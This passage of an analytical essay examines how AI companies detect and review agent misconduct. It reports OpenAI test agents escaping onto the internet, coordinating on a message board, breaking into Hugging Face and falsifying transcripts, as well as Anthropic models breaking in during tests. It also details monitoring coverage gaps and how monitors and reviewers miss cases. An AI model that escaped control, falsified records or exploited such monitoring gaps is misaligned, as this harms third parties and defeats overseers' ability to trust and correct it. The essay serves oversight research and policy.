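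Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Anyone who read the board could have learned why they were so persistent. Of the ExploitGym tasks, 22 per cent had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert of 19 July and a comparison of stolen credentials on 20 July finally showed that the attackers were probably OpenAI's agents. By then, 55 days had passed since the first observation in May.

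*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which confirms that there was a lot of activity to see. Within hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 agents joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

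The investigation does not confirm what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the May events and OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so we only have OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. I find the basic account believable, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that it could have acted sooner. But it leaves out the details that would be most embarrassing, such as who knew in May and why the test continued in June.

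The two reports differ on how trustworthy the records are. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its automated graders and monitors use. Both may be true if they refer to different records, but a reviewer should compare such a transcript with network logs before relying on it.

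### What better monitoring would have changed

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, it had used this monitoring mainly on internal coding and much less on research tests. In preliminary experiments, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these claims because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside their scope.

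OpenAI adds that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But ExploitGym consists of attacks on software, so the same safeguards would presumably also flag many agents that solved their tasks as intended. Such flags would not help a reviewer tell a normal run from one that had got out of control.

An extra day of warning would have been valuable, but OpenAI already had two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the May observation. A new alert on 10 July might have gone to people who believed, as their colleagues had in June, that the test could continue.

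OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than its new monitors. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test.

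OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation (including unauthorised coordination between agents), which teams must take part, and who decides whether to stop or restart an activity. It is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. These changes would address most of what went wrong between May and July, as long as people follow them.

The 30-minute rule could lead staff to dismiss real warnings. If most alerts turn out to be false, every pause will delay researchers' work, and staff will feel pressure to find an innocent explanation before the half hour is up. Anthropic's reviewers have shown that people can be too quick to call a flag a false positive. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone who was not on call re-examine the dismissed alerts.

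### Comparing the causes

| | Contractor chats | Break-ins during tests | Training environments | Agents' message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Start | May 2025 | January 2026 | Undisclosed | May 2026 |
| Evidence at the time | Raw transcripts without flags | Complete transcripts | Correct flags | Staff observations and alerts |
| Main failure | The classifier and its log were off | Nobody examined the right transcripts | Reviewers misjudged flags | Information did not reach leaders, and staff let a test continue |
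| How it came to light | Unclear | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparations for METR | Undisclosed | An alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Delay | About 11 months | Up to about 7 months | Undisclosed | 55 days after staff first saw it |

Hiring more reviewers would have helped most with the training environments, if workload was part of the problem there. It would not have helped with the contractor chats, because there were no flags for reviewers to check. For the break-ins, Anthropic mainly needed monitors that covered the tests. OpenAI needed a rule requiring people to stop a test when they saw something they could not explain away, and a way to get the May observation to someone who could use it.

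In three of the cases, people had assumed the environment was safe. Anthropic applied a setting meant for internal use to tens of thousands of outside contractors. It also believed that its security tests had no internet access and that a model attacking a company in them therefore could not do any harm. At OpenAI, hacking was part of the test. In each case, the assumption gave staff a reason to monitor less or to worry less about what they saw. The dismissed training flags fit this pattern less clearly, because the purpose of that review was to find flaws.

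Three of the four cases come from Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that it reviews its systems worse than other companies do. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts and published what it found, and The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that never searches will have no such failures to report, so ranking developers by the failures they disclose would penalise those that search most thoroughly.

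The disclosures are also incomplete. Anthropic redacted parts of its August report, according to The Next Web. Before publication, it asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check a draft for omissions. The model objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that the model rated among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not restore the incident. It may have had good security reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether the missing incident fits one of the four patterns.

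Outside investigators face limits too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

The largest gap in the public record is about warnings that people handled well. Neither company has published how many alerts like the one of 27 June its staff receive, or how often they stop a test as a result. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the June decision by OpenAI's responders was a rare mistake or company practice.

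## How can a company show that its review works?

A company that confirms few cases of misconduct may have well-behaved agents, or its review may miss most of their misconduct. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions for review, and either explanation could account for that share.

Larger counts are just as hard to interpret, because the true total depends on the detection rate. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had spotted 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its work. There were about 30 such edits in total if OpenAI detects 90 per cent of them, but about 170 if it detects 16 per cent. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that its incident reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

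### The whole-process detection rate

Misconduct leads to an escalation only if a monitor examines the activity and flags it, the filters keep the flag, and a reviewer recognises the problem. The share of misconduct that gets this far is:

detection = coverage × share flagged × share surviving the filters × share that reviewers escalate

Suppose a company monitors a quarter of its agents' activity. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the misconduct it examines, the filters keep 90 per cent of those flags, and reviewers escalate 80 per cent of the concerning cases they receive. The whole process then detects 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.162, or about 16 per cent, of all misconduct. The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90 per cent of the misconduct it examines, even though about 84 per cent of all misconduct never reaches anyone with the authority to act.

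The formula also helps a company decide what to fix. A perfect monitor would raise detection only from 16 to 18 per cent. Monitoring everything with the existing monitor would raise it to 65 per cent, if reviewers stayed as accurate while reviewing four times as many flags.

If a review detects only 16 per cent of cases, a year without a confirmed case is weak evidence that none occurred. If there had been ten cases, the company would have had a 17 per cent chance of finding none (0.838^10). The chance falls below 5 per cent only with 17 or more cases.

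### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the shares gives an exact result if the company measures each share on the cases that the previous stage passed on. Testing the stages separately can give a wrong result, because a case that is hard for the monitor is often hard for the reviewer too. Suppose half of all misconduct is blatant and every stage catches it. Of the subtle half, the monitor flags 80 per cent, the filters keep 80 per cent and reviewers escalate 60 per cent. In separate tests on the full mix, the stages would score 90, 90 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 65 per cent. The true figure for monitored activity is 69 per cent, because most of the cases that reach the reviewers are blatant.

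Coverage can cause a much larger error. The formula uses the share of misconduct that monitors examine, but companies usually know only the share of activity. If the monitored quarter of activity contains only 5 per cent of the misconduct, detection falls from 16 to 3 per cent. If the company monitors its riskiest quarter and that contains 60 per cent of the misconduct, detection rises to 39 per cent. The pessimistic case is realistic, because Anthropic's break-ins took place in tests that its routine monitoring mostly did not cover.

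Repeated misconduct gives a company more chances to catch it. If it occurs in ten independent sessions, the company has an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if all ten happen in one environment, and the company monitors a quarter of its environments, it monitors either all ten or none, and the chance falls to about 25 per cent. Detection may also come too late if an earlier session has already done the damage.

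### What GovAI asked companies to publish

In its 2026 study, GovAI knew of only two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about how effective their offline monitoring is. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are artificial cases containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might attempt.

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not assess the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks survived the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports says little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI therefore recommended that companies:

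1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

The first three figures multiply to the whole-process detection rate, because the second one combines the monitor with its filters.

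**Coverage.** OpenAI has come close to meeting this recommendation. In October 2026 it said it monitored all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the claim to all internal deployments that use tools.

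*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an outside estimate of the older system's coverage. METR and Redwood Research found that 99.2 per cent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that ran through the Responses API, another internal route, the estimate was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The estimate covered only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. The difference between the two routes shows why GovAI wants separate figures for each type of deployment. Anthropic has published only a range, which predates the expansion of its monitoring in August.

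GovAI wants companies to measure the share of attacks that reach a person. In one small test, Anthropic's filters forwarded four of five planted transcripts, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In one, OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident and an alert reached the security team. This test did check whether an alert reached a person, but one incident isn't enough to estimate the share.

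OpenAI's system also has more stages that can miss a real case. Activation probes screen much of the activity, a model reads what they flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. Sensitive work gets a further automated investigation before a person receives an alert. If three stages each passed on 95 per cent of the real cases they received, about 86 per cent would reach a person.

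**Escalation by reviewers.** Neither company appears to have published this share, so there is no public figure to compare with the 80 per cent in the worked example. Studies of radiologists and programmers suggest that the actual share could be much lower.

OpenAI has disclosed the most about delays in detection and review. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, the system flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

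The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and no outsider has published a validation of the replay. But both cases involved an agent escaping onto the internet, and alerts of that sort should get the fastest response. Figures for the typical and longest delays over several months would be more useful. Anthropic has not disclosed its delays.

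Neither company has settled whether its test attacks are realistic. Better reporting can't settle this, because a company would need to know what real attacks look like.

### Synthetic test cases

Staff send each planted transcript through the normal process without warning the reviewers, and record where it stops. If they place the transcripts at random in ordinary traffic, they can also test whether the monitors run where they should.

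Test results overstate the detection rate when the test cases are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose the process catches 95 per cent of blatant misconduct and 40 per cent of subtle misconduct. A test set with 80 blatant and 20 subtle cases would give a detection rate of 84 per cent. If real misconduct has the opposite mix, the true rate is 51 per cent. A company can limit this problem by publishing results for each kind of misconduct, so that readers can weight them by the mix they expect.

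The company also needs at least 29 test cases, all of them caught, to claim 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. To make separate claims about sabotage, data theft and careless deletion, it needs 29 cases of each kind.

Other tests put a live model in a staged situation, which the model may recognise as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often "metagamed" (roughly, reasoned about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. One might have expected them to behave better when they thought someone was checking. Models that did well in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

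Tests on real incidents are less artificial. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to test its monitors on incidents that people had found, or on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI tested its new safeguards on a small set of internal incidents. They caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a set probably lacks the hardest cases, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

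Test cases also lose value once staff have used them to improve a monitor. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR recommended keeping some alignment tests off-limits for any kind of optimisation. It makes sense to keep some planted transcripts off-limits too.

### Agreement between reviewers

A company can have two people judge the same flagged transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts. This measures whether the outcome depends on who happens to read the case. Suppose each of them reads the same 100 transcripts and calls 8 concerning, but they choose only 4 of the same ones. They agree on 92 cases, which sounds impressive. Two people who each picked 8 at random would agree on about 85. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

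κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 12 cases that at least one of them found concerning.

High agreement doesn't establish that the reviewers are right, because they may both defer to the monitor or use the same definition that leaves out an important kind of misconduct. Planting a few cases among the 100 would help show whether reviewers agree because they judge well or because they make the same mistakes. GovAI's recommendations do not include reviewer agreement, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish it for transcript review.

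### Random audits of what nobody flagged

To find misconduct that nobody thought to plant and no monitor flagged, people have to read unflagged transcripts.

If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find nothing concerning, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of unflagged transcripts are concerning. At ten minutes each, this takes about 167 hours. For a company with 10 million transcripts a day, however, 0.3 per cent would be 30,000 a day. A clean sample therefore can't rule out rare misconduct, and it rules out common misconduct only if reviewers notice the problems in the transcripts they read.

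A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling risky activity more heavily. Suppose 1,000 unflagged transcripts come from agents that can change the company's safeguards, and people read a random 300 of them. If nine of the 1,000 were concerning, the sample would miss all nine only about 4 per cent of the time. Reading the sample would take fifty hours and give a useful upper limit on the number of concerning transcripts in this most dangerous group, though not in the others.

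OpenAI has automated one form of auditing. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends to the next stage a random 5 per cent of the activity its probes do not flag. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to that stage.

The sample adds little detection. If the probes caught 90 per cent of misconduct, the sample would raise the share sent to the next stage to 90.5 per cent. It is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss. Three concerning cases in the sample would suggest about 60 in all the activity that the probes did not flag, although the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175 because the count is so small. The next stage is also a model, so OpenAI would still not learn about misconduct that both stages miss.

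### What METR has been able to check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophic sabotage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR also asked for evidence of the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and received some. It considered testing the monitors on its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but decided against it because the behaviours did not closely match those Anthropic was looking for.

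METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure makes the chain of thought less reliable evidence for monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with those of employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one such employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the reliability of its monitoring.

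METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It recommended raising Claude Code monitoring coverage from 10 per cent to nearly 100, and having people try to defeat the review processes. It also wanted Anthropic to use several different models for important automated reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

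A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without endorsing the evidence for it. METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about the automation of research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but its own tests and the model's public record persuaded it that the risk was very low.

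METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks and found weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes similar access at OpenAI. For three weeks, a METR employee and a Redwood employee could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards. Cross notes that the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The evaluators also examined the system only as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI had changed it considerably by the time the summary appeared in October. Charnock and colleagues expect this problem to recur because companies change their monitoring continuously.

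METR's two sabotage reviews contain no measured detection rate for the whole process, and the exercise at OpenAI focused on coverage and on whether agents could disable the monitoring. Outsiders have therefore published little about how good the human reviewers' judgement is. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could examine escalation rules and queues to check whether flagged cases reach suitable reviewers in time to prevent harm. Planting test cases in those queues would also test the reviewers' judgement.

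### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than the systems in those industries.

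The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the guidelines ask of monitoring:

- live monitors with high recall for misaligned actions;
- urgent alerts that reach a person on call, and an automatic pause before a run can do harm;
- transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which they would block a run.

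Secure transcripts may be the most valuable item, because audits and investigations depend on accurate records. The automatic pause would help in a case like OpenAI's alert of June 2026. But high recall usually means more false alarms, which put more pressure on staff to loosen the monitors.

To support a claim of high recall, a developer would need to give a number, describe the test cases behind it and include activity that the monitors do not examine. It would also need to show that people respond correctly to alerts, unless the pause is fully automatic. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them without showing anything about the agents its employees or customers use.

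In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but considers it far better than current practice, if OpenAI implements all of it.

### Why companies withhold the details

Anthropic says it redacts its reports mainly to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, in addition to keeping known monitoring weaknesses from future models. In the Opus 4.6 report, it attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found all five reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but METR was free to say that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

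GovAI says that outsiders cannot assess the monitoring from what the companies publish now. OpenAI itself argued in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

A company can meet most of GovAI's requests without revealing its monitors' instructions or thresholds, because the requests are mostly for percentages. The most sensitive figure is coverage by type of deployment, because it shows which types are monitored least. A company can show outside evaluators the breakdown and publish a range. At OpenAI, outside evaluators similarly wrote a 61-page internal report and a short public summary. The share of planted cases that reviewers escalate is far less sensitive, because it reveals nothing about how a company trains its models and very little about how to avoid its monitors.

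## Who answers for the review, and to whom?

Measuring a detection rate accurately does not determine who has to act when the rate is low. Within a company, that depends on how powers are divided. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to demand explanations from companies, but most of their rules rely on the company to notice a problem first.

### Who decides what inside the company

At least four decisions lie behind a single flag. Someone chooses the severity at which a case goes to a person, someone may close the case, someone can stop the agent, and someone can let it start again. AI companies have published little about who holds these powers. One sensible division would be:

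| Decision | Who could hold it | Risk if the team under review holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Safety staff, with a senior manager approving changes | The team raises it when flags slow its work |
| Closing a case | The reviewer, plus a second person for severe cases | An innocent explanation wins too easily |
| Stopping an agent | Anyone on call | The agent keeps running while people look for a manager |
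| Restarting it | A senior person who does not own the project | The deadline decides |

None of these risks requires bad faith. Suppose the reviewer in the case of the borrowed access key reports to the head of the project that used the key, who also writes her annual appraisal. If she upholds the flag, the project will lose two weeks. Even if nobody tells her to close the case, she can see that her manager would prefer it.

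A separate reporting line removes that pressure, but it also moves the reviewer further from people who know what the agent was supposed to do. US bank regulators accept this trade-off and care more about the rigour of a review than about the reviewer's place in the organisation. At a minimum, a reviewer should be able to take a disagreement to someone outside her line of management who can stop the work.

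Anthropic's review of training environments shows how hard it is to keep the roles of reviewer and owner separate. After the overhaul in April 2026, every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. The company now expects its reviewers to work more closely with the environments' owners. The owners' explanation is useful evidence because they know best what a task is meant to test. But it shouldn't be enough to close a case, since they also have the most work to do if a reviewer upholds a flag.

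A reviewer can report that she has too many cases, but only management can reassign staff on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work.

### Records, whistleblowers and boards

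A written record of each decision lets people establish later who knew what. OpenAI has not explained why its staff let a security test continue in June 2026, and it disputes British Columbia's account of who decided against calling the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A good record would include what the reviewer read, what she didn't open, what she recommended, who decided and why, and whether anyone disagreed. It also protects the reviewer if a manager overrules her. Writing records for 50 transcripts a week would take a few hours. For thousands of routine dismissals, a short reason and a name would have to be enough.

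Staff who think a manager has suppressed a warning need another way to report it. Anthropic lists three channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It also has a policy against retaliation. The anonymous channel has the narrowest scope. A reviewer may be right that a colleague wrongly closed a case but unable to name a commitment that the company broke, so this channel may not cover the complaint.

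Anthropic shares its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect board members and, over time, a majority of the board. According to The Next Web, the Trust can now also demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so by August 2026.

The audit power is more useful for checking human review, because replacing directors is a slow and blunt response to a disputed report. The trustees could reasonably have used the audit power on the August report, since Anthropic had just corrected its previous report and senior staff had argued on both sides about whether to raise the company's risk level. The trustees may have had good reasons to wait, and there is no public evidence on whether the power has made staff more careful. The power also helps only if the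 trustees hear about such disputes in time.

### When reviewers take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them with little practice, yet much of the blame fell on them.

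A transcript reviewer could end up in the same position. If her company doubles her caseload without giving her more time and she closes a case that turns out to be sabotage, the company can truthfully say that a trained person examined it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies worsen the problem by making flawed algorithms seem safe. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then let the public review the case before the algorithm is adopted.

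Both arguments have good replies. Elish's argument is about who gets the blame, so it supports giving operators more control at least as much as it supports removing them. Green's argument is strongest where a person approves an algorithm's recommendations one at a time, but human review at AI companies is often meant to find out what the system is doing. The OpenAI reviewers who traced an agent's behaviour to badly worded instructions did something useful even if they missed other cases. An imperfect reviewer is also better than none, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because she is there.

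That last condition is hard to meet, and Green's critique is strong on this point. Companies cite human review as a reason for confidence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its reviewers recognise misconduct. Green's demand for evidence before anyone relies on oversight would apply to them almost unchanged.

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision if she:

- could see the evidence that mattered, or knew that some was missing;
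- had the training and time to judge it;
- could stop the activity, or reach someone who could;
- knew what the company expected of her;
- could uphold a flag without harming her own career.

Even then, she should answer for carelessness or dishonesty, not for every miss. If tests with planted transcripts show that careful reviewers miss 30 per cent of concerning cases, and managers keep the process as it is, they have accepted that rate. It covers an ordinary mistake by a reviewer who read the whole transcript, but not a miss by one who closed the case without opening it.

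### What European law requires

Of the main laws covered here, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, and only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score loan applicants or screen job candidates, and many medical devices. Most chatbots and coding agents fall outside the category.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. They must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. The clinicians who followed a biased model's predictions did hardly better when they also saw explanations. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch.

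Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This makes double reading a legal requirement. Separate confirmation matters because a second reader who knows the first reader's verdict adds less.

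Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Requiring authority addresses part of Elish's concern, since a hospital could not comply by assigning a nurse who is not allowed to switch off the alerts. Fines for breaches also fall on the organisation, not the person it assigned.

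These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The article does not require anyone to read flagged transcripts. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

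A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, fills in some of the detail. It asks companies to assign responsibility for these risks at every level, up to a board committee or similar body, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

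### What US states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and give staff an anonymous reporting channel. The law prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. A contractor who rates a chatbot's answers probably falls outside that group.

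The law defines critical incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent breaking into a company's systems without injuring anyone may not qualify as one.

A company also has some control over what the state can enforce, because SB 53 lets it write its own framework. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the state could do little about a failure to monitor the company's own agents unless another part of the law applied.

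New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar model, with a shorter reporting period of 72 hours.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Human review | Monitoring | Reporting | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Serious risks and incidents | Only some systems, before sale |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | No | Must keep track of serious incidents | Serious incidents | No, but the voluntary code asks for outside evaluators |
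| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for large companies | No | As the company's own framework sets out | Critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | No | As the company's own framework sets out | Critical incidents within 72 hours | No |

Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Anthropic wants Congress to set common national standards for reporting incidents and publishing test results. It gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthropic says it will revise that part.

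### When nobody has read the evidence

These reporting periods start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. An unread transcript does not obviously start the period, even if it records an entire break-in. Anthropic had complete records of its first break-ins for months before it searched them. It found the April break-in only in late July, so a report in early August would have met a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery.

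Such a rule gives companies an incentive not to review their transcripts. If two developers have the same incident, one that reads its transcripts within a day has to report the incident within about two weeks, while one that doesn't read them may never have to report it.

Starting the reporting period when a monitor raises a flag would produce more reports than any regulator could use. Anthropic's monitors may raise around 100,000 flags a week, nearly all of them false alarms. A better rule would give companies a fixed time to review severe alerts and start the reporting period when that time runs out, whether or not anyone has read them. With three days for review and 15 for reporting, if an alert on 1 March reflected a real incident, the company would have to report it by 19 March. Only a duty to monitor would help with activity that no monitor examines.

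When the duty to report begins also depends on whose knowledge counts. An engineer may notice strange network traffic in May without understanding it, and the legal department may first hear of it in August. If the law counts only what senior staff know, slow escalation postpones the duty. If it counts what any employee has seen, companies have a strong reason to pass observations upward quickly, although they may also flood managers with trivia.

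### Casar's questions to Anthropic

On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17 questions about its break-ins and asked it to publish the logs. They asked whether Anthropic was monitoring the models during each incident, and why Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed nothing (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked which internal rules determine when staff must escalate an incident to leadership or report it to the authorities.

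One of the lawmakers' questions concerned interpretability. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that models' written reasoning is often incomplete. They asked whether the company had used activation probes, or rerun the tests under changed conditions, to check that the models really believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied too heavily on the written reasoning.

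Anthropic replied on 24 August, and nine days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. By his account, the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. It had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, or fully explained its escalation rules. Anthropic claimed that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs.

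Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would help establish when the company first had enough information to act. He presented this as a repeat of an earlier question, but the August letter had asked only whether anyone had warned the company of such a risk and, separately, about Irregular's logging. Counting the silence about network logs as a refusal to answer is therefore a little unfair.

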